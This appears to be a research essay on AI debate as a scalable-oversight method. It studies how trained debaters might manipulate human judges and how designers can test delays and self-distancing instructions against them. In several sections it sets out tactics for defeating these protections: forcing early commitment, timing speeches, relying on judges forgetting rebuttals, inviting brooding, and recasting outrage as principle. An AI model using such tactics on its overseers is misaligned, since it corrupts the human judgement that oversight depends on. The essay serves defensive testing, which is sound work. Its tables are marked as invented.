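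Suppose a designer tests a measure on such questions and obtains these invented results:

| Judge error | Uninformed debaters | Informed debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 40% | 40% |
| With the measure | 30% | 38% |

The apparent benefit is the fall in error when the speeches stay the same:

40 − 30 = 10 points.

The adaptation loss is the rise in error, with the measure in place, when informed debaters replace uninformed ones:

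38 − 30 = 8 points.

The benefit that remains after adaptation is the apparent benefit minus the adaptation loss:

10 − 8 = 2 points.

In 1,000 debates, the measure would appear to prevent 100 wrong verdicts but would prevent only 20 once the debaters knew about it. If the error rate with informed debaters had been 43%, the remaining benefit would have been −3 points, and the hospital would have done better without the measure. The adaptation loss can also be negative, if the honest debater gains more from knowing about the measure than the liar does.

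The cell at the top right, in which judges without the measure read the adapted speeches, is a control. It shows whether the informed debaters have learned to defeat this measure or have simply become more misleading. They might have had more training than the uninformed debaters, or more time to prepare. At 40%, the control shows that their speeches mislead an unprotected judge no more than the old ones did, so the whole 8-point loss is specific to the measure. To calculate the specific part, subtract the change without the measure from the change with it:

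(38 − 30) − (40 − 40) = 8 points.

Now suppose the control had come out at 48%. The adaptation loss would still be 8 points, but the specific part would be

(38 − 30) − (48 − 40) = 0.

The measure would work as well as before, cutting error from 48% to 38%. The original figure of 40% would be too low a baseline, because debaters could also use the more misleading speeches on an unprotected judge. The designer would need a remedy for stronger debaters in general, and replacing the measure might achieve nothing.

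If the control's error rate were well below 40%, say 33%, the debaters would have given up some of their power over an ordinary judge to beat a protected one. It would then be wrong to conclude from comparing 33% with 38% that the measure does harm, because if the hospital dropped it, the debaters would go back to their old speeches and error would return to 40%.

Before the test, the designer should decide how small a measure's remaining benefit must be for the measure to count as defeated. A two-point benefit might justify an accuracy prompt that takes seconds to read, but not a delay that holds up every verdict. Detecting a difference that small would take many debates.

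### When debate itself favours the truth

A high error rate may come from the debate's rules or the question rather than the judge's anger. Kovařík and Carey study this with a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Debaters take turns truthfully revealing features, and the judge updates correctly on each one but stops after N from each side.

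If the answer depends on no more than N features, the honest debater can reveal them all, and the true answer wins. If it depends on even one more, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible, and for some questions the expected error is one half on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kovařík and Carey describe several ways this can go wrong. A question can be unfair because one side has more to prove. If the trial's finding holds only if patients were assigned at random, the deaths were counted properly and few patients dropped out, the honest debater has to establish all three points, while the liar only has to avoid helping. A debate can also be unstable, with the judge changing sides after every speech. Or a liar can stall by raising unlikely problems, each of which takes the honest debater a turn to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience. None of these failures requires emotion, so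 a designer should check that judges who feel no outrage can get the test questions right in the time allowed.

The paper also suggests a simple warning sign: if reversing the order of the speeches changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. In feature debate the advantage goes to the last speaker, though Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring could favour the first speaker in real debates, as it may have done in the detective stories. The problem disappears when each piece of evidence is independent of the others. The judge's final log-odds are then

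p₀ + (strongest N arguments for) − (strongest N arguments against),

where p₀ is the judge's starting opinion, and the order no longer matters.

Kovařík and Carey propose modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong beliefs. Anger at the hospital might then raise or lower p₀, but enough good evidence could still outweigh it. A debater who stirs up new anger during the debate is harder to model, because the bias then depends on the speeches. Kovařík and Carey mention this separately, as finding a "bug" in the human judge, and leave it to future work.

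### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

A designer could instead accept that judges make some systematic errors and ask how many a protocol can survive. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. If μ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

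Pr(the judge is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Irving then adds a rule to a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may pick a class of questions and overwrite the judge's answers however he likes, as long as the class makes up no more than ε of μ. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors on every such class. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

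Li and colleagues have a related rule, under which Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers don't support it although she says they do, so Bob has at least a

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

chance of exposing her by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Applied to the hospital, the rule would favour a case that rests on several trials over one that collapses if the judge misreads a single table. However, Li and colleagues represent human judgement as a fixed answer to each question, which leaves out anger carried over from an earlier speech unless the speech counts as part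 of the question.

Irving's assumption depends heavily on the choice of μ, the distribution of questions. One choice is the natural distribution, the questions people normally meet, and another is the induced distribution, the questions that reach the judge after trained debaters have steered the argument. A judge who is reliable on the natural distribution can be unreliable on the induced one, because debaters gain by steering towards questions the judge gets wrong.

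Suppose a delay cuts judges' error on ordinary questions about medical trials from 6% to 2%, and the remaining errors all come from disputes over the deaths of children. If trained debaters steer half of their debates to the questions judges still get wrong, the judges will be wrong at least half the time. The original test accurately measured error on ordinary questions, but not on the questions these debaters choose. To test a measure, a designer should collect questions from debaters that have trained against it. This is possible because, as Irving notes, their behaviour shows which questions they steer towards. The designer should collect new questions whenever the measure changes, since the debaters may steer towards different ones.

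Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could set ε. Many of the questions people would most want judged have no true answers to compare with the judge's. Dai also worried that Bob could make a sound argument lose by overwriting every answer relevant to it, since those answers may be a tiny fraction of all the answers.

Irving replied to the first point with two options. Sometimes larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and comparing these with the judge's gives some idea of ε. This requires knowing μ, which is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by whether the system can still make progress and not by what is safe.

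The first option is practical for the hospital's disputed trial, because a few statisticians with a week and the full report could establish what the trial found. No such team can settle whether to treat the child or fund the programme, so ε would be a guess for those questions. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, added that a single fraction may be too crude in any case. People err more when they are tired, rushed or stressed. Some of those errors are close to random, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. An ε measured with calm judges would then be too low for judges whom a debater has made angry.

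## Testing a delay before the verdict

A delay is the simplest of the three measures to add to a debate, since the judge only has to wait. Most of the evidence that waiting calms people comes from bargaining experiments in which nobody was trying to counteract its effect, and even there the results are mixed. A designer therefore has to find out whether a delay improves verdicts before testing whether debaters who expect it can undo the improvement.

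### What a delay does when nobody plays against it

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject a small share even though accepting it would leave them better off, partly because the unfairness angers them.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that a wait of about ten minutes raised acceptance of low offers from under 20% to between 60% and 80%. According to their 2010 working paper, they paired 168 students in Maastricht and gave each pair 10 euros to divide. Every responder saw the offer straight away, but half decided at once and half filled in a questionnaire first. No one who decided at once accepted an offer of 1 euro, but 66% of those who filled in the questionnaire first did. For offers of 2 euros, the figures were 16% and 75%. The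 delay made no significant difference to larger offers. Each group had only 42 responders, and fewer received a low offer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A much longer wait did less in another experiment. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the game online with 1,250 people. Proposers could offer either an even split of ten units or eight for themselves and two for the responder. Responders made a decision, then learned that they could change it 24 hours later. For some pairs each unit was worth one euro in cash. For others it was a lottery ticket with an expected value of one euro and a small chance of winning 500, which the researchers used to imitate high stakes. Responders rejected the uneven split this often:

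| Payment | First decision | A day later |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 31 of 112 (28%) | 23 of 112 (21%) |
| Cash | 40 of 94 (43%) | 37 of 94 (39%) |

Rejections fell by a statistically significant amount with lottery tickets but hardly changed with cash. It is hard to say which version a hospital debate resembles, because the stakes are high for the patients but not for the judge.

Ten minutes did more than a day, possibly because the students in Maastricht had not yet decided when their wait began, whereas the online responders had, and would have had to go back on a choice to change their minds. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in stakes, setting and length of delay, but it suggests that a delay may work less well on a judge who has already taken a side.

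Neither experiment shows that waiting makes people more accurate. Accepting 1 euro out of 10 is more profitable than refusing it, but it isn't more correct, and a responder who refuses may reasonably be protesting unfair treatment. Waiting might also make people more willing to accept whatever is put to them. In a debate, that would reduce angry verdicts without helping the judge see which debater is right.

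A delay would be more valuable if it helped judges follow good arguments. In a 2012 study by Paxton, Ungar and Greene, participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings, which most people condemn on instinct, and then read an argument that it was morally acceptable. A strong argument persuaded them more than a weak one, but only when they had time to reflect.

Later experiments failed to reproduce this. Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, ran two replications with Czech students and published their plans in advance. Participants had either two minutes to think about the argument or no time. Among the 347 students in the first replication, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. Among the 717 in the second, the strong argument had a very slight advantage, but extra time did not increase it.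 Herec and colleagues conclude that the original effect either does not exist or depends on the setting or the people studied.

In the 2012 paper's other experiment, people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after solving puzzles in which hasty thinking leads to wrong answers. That result has not held up well either. The entry on *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* in FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists two failed replications, at least one of them of the puzzle experiment. What people think about may matter more than how long they think. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025) describes experiments in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, regardless of how long they took.

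A designer should therefore first test the delay with uninformed debaters, on questions with known answers, such as the result of the hospital's trial. If the delay doesn't reduce judge error, informed debaters have no benefit to undo, and the only reason to test further is that the delay might do harm.

### A hint of adaptation in the bargaining games

In the Maastricht experiment, proposers in the delay version knew that responders would have to wait, because the instructions told everyone about the questionnaire and when it would take place. These proposers made somewhat lower offers. The share who offered 0 or 1 euro differed between the two versions, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Grimm and Mengel suggest that proposers partly anticipated that responders would accept more after waiting.

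The proposers could have earned more by adapting further. Given how responders behaved, the most profitable offer was 5 euros without the delay and 1 euro with it. The delay calmed responders, but it also made it more profitable to treat them worse. In the online experiment, proposers did not know that responders could reconsider, so its results can't show whether proposers would adapt.

Debaters have more options than proposers because they choose their words as well as an amount. Research on persuasion and memory suggests four ways a debater could adapt to a delay: provoke the judge into committing early, choose when to speak, make claims whose effect outlasts that of their rebuttals, or give the judge something to brood on. A researcher can test each tactic by writing it into speeches while keeping the facts the same. This shows whether the tactic would work, and a separate test with trained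 debaters shows whether they discover it.

### Anger that turns into a commitment

Anger usually fades, but a decision someone makes while angry can outlast it. A debater that knows about the delay could put its most infuriating material at the start and press the judge to take a position immediately. By the time the delay begins, the judge would already have a view to defend, so the debater would no longer need the judge to be angry.

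Andrade and Ariely (2009), in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, tested whether a decision made under an emotion can prolong that emotion's influence on later decisions. They showed 51 people either a film clip about a man fired by an arrogant boss or a funny clip from the TV series *Friends*. Each person then received an unfair ultimatum offer of $2.50 out of $10. In the angry group, 73% rejected it, compared with 40% in the happy group.

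Everyone then spent about 20 minutes on a dull task with neutral pictures. On a nine-point scale, the angry group's anger rating fell from 5.2 before the game to 2.8 after the task, while the happy group's rose from 1.3 to 3.1. The remaining difference between the groups was small enough to be chance. The participants then played again, this time as proposers. The once-angry group kept $5.80 for themselves on average, and the once-happy group kept $6.50. Andrade and Ariely argue that people who had rejected an unfair offer inferred that they cared about fairness and then acted accordingly. In a final game, in which the other player had to accept any offer, the once-angry group still kept less ($7.00 against $8.00), but this difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

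The experiment compared anger with happiness and had no neutral group, so the lasting difference may have come from the happy participants. It was also small. The claim that the first decision carried the effect forward rests on a correlation, because the researchers assigned the film clips at random but not the decisions. People who care about fairness would reject an unfair offer and later make a fair one whichever clip they watched.

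No one seems to have directly replicated the anger experiment. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a different paper that Ariely had co-written, on honesty, after other researchers presented evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments. Ariely has denied fabricating the data. The retraction is another reason to repeat the anger experiment before relying on it, though it isn't evidence against that experiment.

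Other research supports this. Andrade and Ariely describe work by Pocheptsova and Novemsky in which a passing mood affected later judgements only if the researchers had asked people to evaluate the object while the mood lasted. Newswise reports that in experiments by Carlson and Russo, mock jurors interpreted new evidence with a bias towards the side they already thought was winning. Prospective jurors showed more of this bias than students on nearly every measure.

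In the hospital debate, suppose the debater for the child's treatment is lying about the trial. It opens by arguing that it is unjust to abandon a sick child, and the protocol calls for an interim verdict after the first exchange. The judge favors treating the child, then reads the honest debater's account of the trial as an attack on that decision. Ten minutes later the judge is calm but still thinks the trial failed.

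To test for this, a researcher can prepare two versions of the liar's speeches, with the inflammatory passage either in the first speech or in the last. Half of the judges who read each version give an interim verdict after the first exchange, and all of them wait ten minutes before the final one. Suppose the judges make these invented rates of error:

| Inflammatory passage | Interim verdict | No interim verdict |
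|---|---|---|
| First speech | 42% | 32% |
| Last speech | 34% | 31% |

An interim verdict raises error by 10 points after early outrage but by only 3 points when the outrage comes later. The extra cost of combining early outrage with an interim verdict is

(42 − 32) − (34 − 31) = 7 points.

Judges should also rate their anger and disgust just after the speeches and again after the delay. If error stays high while both ratings return to normal, the commitment has probably outlasted the feeling. If the ratings stay high too, the delay may be too short.

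A designer can counter this by not asking for an interim verdict and forbidding debaters to ask for one, but a judge can still decide privately after the first speech. Carlson and Russo suggest warning jurors not to lean even slightly towards either side until they have heard all the evidence, and cite unpublished evidence that people who know about this bias can avoid it, or at least greatly reduce it. A designer could run a separate version of the test that adds this warning, to check whether it helps more than the ban alone.

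### Choosing when to speak

The delay may also change which speaking position is best. Miller and Campbell showed this in 1959 with arguments from a civil trial. People who read one side right after the other and gave their opinion a week later tended to favour the side they read first. People who read the two sides a week apart and gave their opinion right after the second tended to favour the side they read last.

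One explanation is that people forget quickly at first and more slowly later. Just after the second speech, the first has already faded while the second is fresh. After a long wait, both have faded to a similar extent, and any lasting advantage of being first can show. Suppose that a speech's influence t minutes after it ends is proportional to (1 + t)^(−b), and that being first multiplies a speech's influence by P. If the second speech ends g minutes after the first and the judge then waits d minutes, the first speech's influence relative to the second's is

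R = P × [(1 + d) / (1 + g + d)]^b.

The first speaker has the advantage when R is above 1. With the invented values P = 1.1, b = 0.5 and g = 5, R is 0.45 when there is no delay, so the second speaker is far ahead. R rises to 0.91 after a ten-minute delay and 1.06 after an hour, and the first speaker gains the advantage at about 23 minutes. If the ten-minute delay comes between the speeches instead, g rises to 15 and R falls to 0.28, which is lower than with no delay.

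These numbers are only an illustration, and the evidence for the pattern is uneven. Insko varied the timing of the arguments and the measurements again in 1964, but Wilson and Miller reproduced the pattern only in part in 1968. These experiments used delays of days or weeks, so they cannot show whether ten minutes would give the first speaker any advantage. Order can matter even without a delay, as it may have in the AI debates about detective stories, and the effect of a delay would be added to that effect.

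A debater that knew the timetable could exploit it if the protocol let debaters choose when to speak. The debater arguing for the child's treatment might want to go first if the hospital's committee votes the next day, and last if the committee breaks for lunch between the speeches. Even in a fixed order, a debater can choose when to make its main point. Saving that point for its last speech keeps it fresh in the committee's memory and may leave the opponent no chance to answer.

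A researcher can test whether the position of the delay changes the effect of speaking order. Each case would be run in both orders, with the delay after the last speech for some judges, between the speeches for others, and no delay for the rest, which makes six versions. The effect of order is the difference between the share of judges who choose a debater when it speaks first and the share who choose it when it speaks last. The researcher can then compare this difference across the three delay conditions. A second set of debates, in which debaters are told about the delay and choose whether to speak first or last, would show whether they pick the turn that gives them an advantage.

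A designer can remove much of the opportunity by assigning the order at random after the debaters have written their opening speeches. A rule against new claims in the last speech would stop a debater from saving its main point for the end. For important decisions, two groups of judges could read the same debate in opposite orders, and if they disagreed widely, that would be a reason not to rely on either verdict.

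### Claims that outlast their rebuttal

Waiting also gives the judge time to forget. A liar may lose an exchange about the trial but still benefit if the judge later remembers the false claim better than the rebuttal.

Psychologists have studied a similar pattern, the sleeper effect, since the Second World War. People discount a message at first, for example because they distrust its source, but are more persuaded by it later. They may have forgotten why they doubted it, or they may remember the reason but no longer connect it with the message.

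Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of results. On average, people who had a reason to discount a message moved towards it by 0.08 standard deviations over time. People who had never seen the message moved by the same amount, so there was no overall sleeper effect in the strict sense. But messages that came with a reason to trust them lost 0.21 standard deviations of influence, so the gap between trusted and distrusted messages narrowed.

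The effect was clearer when people were willing and able to think about a message and learned only afterwards of a reason to discount it. Their agreement then rose by 0.25 standard deviations. Kumkale and Albarracín also found a larger rise when the reason to discount the message had initially cancelled out its influence. Debates come close to these conditions because the judge is paying attention, the rebuttal comes after the claim, and a good rebuttal cancels the claim's effect.

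But the effect should be weaker in debates. The average wait before the first delayed measurement in the experiments was 18 days, and a judge is unlikely to forget a rebuttal in ten minutes. Most of the experiments also gave people a reason to distrust the source, whereas a debater's rebuttal offers evidence about the claim itself, which may be easier to remember.

The effects of factual corrections do fade, though. In two experiments with 6,983 people, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but that the effects had largely disappeared within two weeks. *You don't have to tell a story!*, a set of three experiments on correcting misinformation, also found that corrections generally worked better when tested immediately than after a delay.

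A delay may also remove the penalty for inflammatory language. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on health headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!", which Petrova (2025) describes in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. The Chinese participants at first believed these headlines less than plain ones, but their belief had risen after two weeks in some experiments and after 54 days in another. It rose even when the researchers showed them the original headline again, including the sensational opening. The headlines were true, so the experiments don't show that sensational wording helps falsehoods. But they do suggest that a debater has less reason to moderate its tone when the verdict comes much later.

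Very long delays can also distort what a judge remembers. Sherrod (1985), in *Trial Delay as a Source of Bias in Jury Decision Making*, reviewed research relevant to civil trials in which jurors decide liability first and damages much later. People tend to remember an overall theme and reconstruct the evidence to fit it. They also recall more of what agrees with their existing view, and may change their attitudes to justify an earlier decision. Sherrod concluded that damages set two years after the liability verdict would probably be quite different from damages set straight after it. A judge who remembers the hospital debate as the story of an abandoned child may likewise misremember the trial as a failure.

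The test needs one important false claim about the trial, which the honest debater rebuts by pointing to the right page of the report. Each judge gives one verdict, either immediately or after ten minutes, a day or two weeks, then says whether they believe the claim and tries to recall the rebuttal. The researcher also needs cases where the claim is true and the rebuttal false, because forgetting the rebuttal should then make judges more accurate. If forgetting causes the errors, they will become more common over time when the claim is false and less common when it is true. Informed debaters should write one set of speeches for an immediate verdict and another for a verdict in two weeks, so the researcher can see whether they learn to rely on the judge's poor memory.

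The simplest protection is to keep the delay short. If the verdict must wait days, reminders may help. Chae and colleagues found that simple reminders of a correction made its effect last significantly longer. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) found that improvements lasted when people confidently recognised a headline as one they had seen corrected. Corrections that showed the false and true versions together produced this confident recognition most often. A reminder for the hospital's judge would therefore put the false claim about the deaths beside the figure from the report.

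Adding detail to a rebuttal does not reliably solve the problem. *Debunking* (Chan et al., 2017) combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 people. More detailed corrections did more to reduce false beliefs, but they were also associated with those beliefs persisting more. The designer should test short and detailed reminders separately.

### Thinking that hardens a view

Besides calming down or forgetting, a judge may keep thinking about the case during the delay, which can strengthen the first reaction instead of correcting it.

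In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser studied what he called mere thought. People who spent time thinking about something they already liked or disliked tended to feel more strongly in the same direction, even though they had learned nothing new. Thinking can also strengthen anger. In an experiment Bushman published in 2002, people hit a punching bag after someone had insulted them. Those who thought about that person ended up angrier than those who thought about getting fit. People who sat quietly for a couple of minutes instead were the least aggressive afterwards.

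Reasons that people produce themselves seem especially persistent. Chan and colleagues found that false beliefs survived correction better when people had generated reasons to support them. In the sleeper-effect research, Kumkale and Albarracín describe an experiment by Mazursky and Schul about a new car. Some participants had to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments for it. Their agreement with the discredited message later rose by 0.59 standard deviations. Among people without these instructions, agreement fell by 0.26 standard deviations, though this decrease could be due to chance.

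A debater that expects a delay could therefore end with something for the judge to dwell on instead of another argument. In the hospital debate, it might draw attention to how the child's family would experience a refusal and leave the judge to work out what follows. The opponent would have nothing definite to rebut, and the judge could finish persuading themselves during the delay. The other debater could do the same with the ten deaths. No experiment has tested this in a debate, but it is a natural tactic for a trained debater to find.

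How the judge spends the delay may therefore matter as much as how long it lasts. In both experiments that found a benefit from a short wait or a fall in anger, participants had something else to do. Andrade and Ariely's participants looked at neutral pictures. Each student in Maastricht filled in a questionnaire that asked about favourite colours, set problems like those in intelligence tests, or asked for opinions on social justice. Grimm and Mengel found no significant difference between the questionnaires' effects, but the groups were probably too small to rule out a difference.

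A designer can compare three ways of spending the same ten minutes:

- sitting alone with the case and no other task
- doing an absorbing task that has nothing to do with it
- reading the relevant pages of the trial report.

Within each group, some judges should read ordinary closing speeches and others should read speeches that invite brooding. If the speeches that invite brooding raise error only among judges who spend the delay alone with the case, giving judges an unrelated task is enough to counter them. Judges should also list the reasons for their verdict and mark any that neither debater gave. If the judges who sat alone list many such reasons, that would support the explanation that they persuaded themselves.

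An unrelated task takes up time the judge could spend reflecting, which is a drawback if reflection improves moral judgement. The failed Czech replications suggest that this drawback may be small. Reading the report seems more useful, but angry judges may look for passages that support their side, much as the freelancers in Recchia's experiment became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. It would be safer for the judge to do the unrelated task first and read the report afterwards, when calmer.

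### Designing the delay

The safest place for a delay is between the last speech and the verdict. A delay between speeches helps the last speaker, at least in theory. It also lets that speaker provoke new anger just before the vote, after the old anger has faded. A protocol with a break for practical reasons, such as a two-day hearing, should still have a delay at the end.

A delay of 10 to 20 minutes is reasonable to test first. Ten minutes was enough to change decisions in the ultimatum game, and 20 minutes was enough for the anger from a film clip to fade. Corrections lose most of their effect over days or weeks, so a short delay should let the judge calm down without forgetting much. Outrage about a dying child may last longer than anger from a film clip, and the designer should check this by asking a separate group of judges to rate their anger at intervals. A ten-minute delay adds about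 167 hours of waiting to 1,000 debates with one judge each, so the designer should lengthen it only with evidence that the extra time helps.

Interim verdicts are best left out of any protocol that uses a delay. The evidence that an early decision outlasts the anger behind it is thin, but an interim verdict doesn't improve the final decision enough to justify the risk. Researchers who want interim verdicts to see when judges change their minds should collect them from a separate group of judges, because asking for a verdict may create the commitment they are trying to measure.

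Experimenters will find it harder to decide whether to show the judge the transcript again. A judge relying on memory may remember a vivid claim better than a dull correction, but rereading the inflammatory passages just before the verdict could undo the calming effect of the wait. The headline experiments raise another doubt, since seeing the sensational wording again did not restore readers' original scepticism.

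A compromise is to show the judge only the disputed factual claims, each beside its rebuttal and the relevant passage of the trial report. The judge of the hospital debate would see the two accounts of the deaths and the table that shows which is correct, but not the speeches about the child or the ten strangers. Someone has to choose the extracts, though, and debaters would have an incentive to disguise emotional appeals as factual claims. The designer should therefore compare three groups of judges after the same delay: one that sees nothing, one that sees the whole transcript and one that sees only the disputed claims. Each group should judge speeches by debaters that know what it will be shown.

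Extracts like these are less suitable for the choice between the child and the programme. A summary of the trial alone would leave out any good reason for anger, such as a broken promise to the child. After the delay, judges who have to settle the moral question should be able to reread the whole debate on request, with the disputed facts in front of them.

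## Testing a self-distancing instruction

A judge who rereads the whole debate after a delay will also reread the inflammatory passages. A self-distancing instruction, which asks the judge to read as a detached observer, might weaken their effect. Psychologists have found that this kind of distancing reduces anger, though mostly in people thinking about their own lives. A debater that knows about the instruction could respond with arguments that still work on a detached reader, such as a general moral principle or a description of how outraged other people are.

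### How self-distancing works

The psychologists Ethan Kross, Ozlem Ayduk and their colleagues developed self-distancing as a way to think about a painful experience without reliving it. People tend to replay such an event through their own eyes, but in the visual version of the technique they picture it from further away, as an onlooker would. In the verbal version, they silently use their own name instead of "I", so a judge named Maria would ask herself why Maria is angry. *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* describes this change of wording as a relatively effortless way to leave one's usual self-centred viewpoint.

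Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman tested the visual version on people they had just provoked. Ohio State University's *"Self-Distancing" Can Help People Calm Aggressive Reactions* (2012) describes how 94 students solved difficult anagrams while an experimenter kept interrupting and finally scolded them for not following directions. The students then mentally replayed the scene for 45 seconds. Some watched it from a distance, some relived it through their own eyes, and a control group was not told how to view it. Those who watched from a distance felt less angry and had fewer aggressive thoughts than either other group. In a second experiment, 95 students could blast noise at a supposed partner who had insulted them. Those who had taken the distant view chose shorter and quieter blasts than the others.

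These experiments are especially useful because they include a control group. Several others compare distance only with immersion, so they can't show whether distance calms people or immersion upsets them. *Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes*, for example, found that athletes were less angry and aggressive after a provocation when they took a distant view than when they took an immersed one. A designer needs to compare distancing with no instruction, because judges in a debate would normally have none.

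Estimates of the average effect vary. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) combined 230 results and found that a distant perspective weakened emotions by 0.52 standard deviations. Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults*, looked only at adults reflecting on stressful events from their own lives. Across 25 experiments with 2,397 people, distance outperformed immersion by 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.33), but given the quality of the evidence, they were unsure whether the benefit was real. *The Impact of Perspective Change As a Cognitive Reappraisal Strategy on Affect* reports that a third-person view was associated with less anger in five studies, but in another it increased anger when people also asked themselves why the event had happened.

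Distance can also change how people reason without improving their mood. Kross and Grossmann report two such experiments in *Boosting wisdom* (2011). In the first, 57 students and recent graduates who had not found jobs considered their prospects in a recession. Those who took the view of a distant observer were more likely to admit the limits of their knowledge and to expect circumstances to change. In the second, 54 strongly liberal or conservative students imagined the next four years under the presidential candidate they opposed. One group imagined living through those years in the United States and the other in Iceland. The Iceland group was also more open to uncertainty and change, and afterwards held its political views less strongly. Eight of its 25 members signed up for a discussion group with political opponents, compared with 3 of the 29 in the United States group, a difference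 that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

In both experiments, mood fell by a similar amount whichever perspective people took. A designer who measured only the judges' anger might therefore reject an instruction that improves their verdicts, or keep one that calms them without improving their verdicts.

### From one's own troubles to a stranger's

The instruction may have little effect on the judge in the hospital debate, who has not been insulted or lost a job and may never have met the child. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked 104 students to imagine either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that their best friend's partner had. The students reasoned more wisely about the friend's relationship. When 120 other students repeated the exercise, taking a distant view improved their reasoning about their own relationship to roughly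 the level they showed for a friend's, but did not improve their reasoning about the friend's.

In a third experiment, however, with 469 adults and a story about betrayal, distance did improve reasoning about another person's problem. The effect was small and was significant only among younger adults. Grossmann and Kross suggest that younger people may have looser friendships and so already felt more distant from a friend's problem. If they are right, distance might improve reasoning about a stranger's problem more than about a close friend's. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments considered a stranger.

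Some evidence suggests that the technique works beyond personal memories. In *Third-person self-talk facilitates emotion regulation without engaging cognitive control* (Moser, Dougherty and colleagues, 2017), people looked at upsetting pictures and reflected on their feelings using either "I" or their own name. A vivid speech about a dying child is more like such a picture than like a quarrel with a partner. The technique may also work when feelings are strong. *Does Distanced Self-Talk Facilitate Emotion Regulation* found in two large experiments that the verbal version reduced people's reactions to negative experiences of varying intensity.

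Reasoning wisely is also different from reaching a correct verdict. Grossmann and Kross scored people on how much they said they had considered other viewpoints, how much they valued compromise, whether they wanted more information, and how many outcomes they could foresee. A judge could score well on all four and still misread the hospital's trial. The judge also has to name a winner, so a greater willingness to compromise may not help.

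A designer should therefore start with uninformed debaters and the disputed trial, and compare three groups of judges. One group would receive the self-distancing instruction, another a neutral instruction of the same length, and the third no instruction. If the neutral instruction works as well, the benefit comes from making judges pause. Giving the instruction before the first speech may also keep judges from committing early, and calming them later might not undo such a commitment.

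### Outrage restated as a principle

Suppose the instruction works against ordinary speeches. The debater for the child's treatment has been describing the child's last months, and that story moves a judge less when the judge keeps a distance. An informed debater could drop the story and argue that a life has no price. This claim doesn't depend on picturing the child, and it seems just as compelling to an observer in another country. It also distracts from the fact that both options cost the same and save lives. The debater for the programme could also argue from a general principle, that every life counts equally.

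Construal-level theory, a well-known theory in psychology, predicts that self-distancing would make this tactic stronger. It holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. A guest thinks of a wedding a year away as a celebration of love, but the day before thinks about what to wear and how to get there. The distance can be in time, in space, between people, or in how unlikely something is. Moral principles are abstract, so distance should make people rely on them more and on the details of a case less. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged moral transgressions more harshly when the acts were psychologically distant, which fits this prediction.

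In *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) found the opposite across four experiments, with moral judgements becoming more extreme when people thought concretely. Žeželj and Jokić then tried to resolve the conflict with four larger experiments in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. Distance in time had no consistent effect. Social distance made judgements harsher, as Eyal and colleagues had reported. "Why" questions, which should encourage abstract thinking, led to milder judgements than "how" questions did.

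Social distance is the closest of these to a self-distancing instruction, so the one successful replication is a reason to take the tactic seriously. The milder judgements after "why" questions suggest a possible defence. Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, consider that result fairly robust because three research groups in different countries had found it. Eyal, Liberman and Trope, in a reply published alongside it, tested an explanation on 83 students. Students who considered why someone had committed a transgression thought more about the circumstances and less about the moral value at stake than students who considered how. Asking a judge why the hospital has to choose might bring its limited budget to mind. But the difference in how harshly the students judged was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and a "why" question may provoke more anger, as it did in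 the experiment mentioned earlier.

The theory's basic claim, that distance makes thinking more abstract, has fared badly in recent large tests. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, published in 2026, tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The main measure was whether people described actions by their purpose or by the steps involved. These were the effects in standard deviations, where a positive number supports the theory:

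| Type of distance | Original study | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | no direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 |

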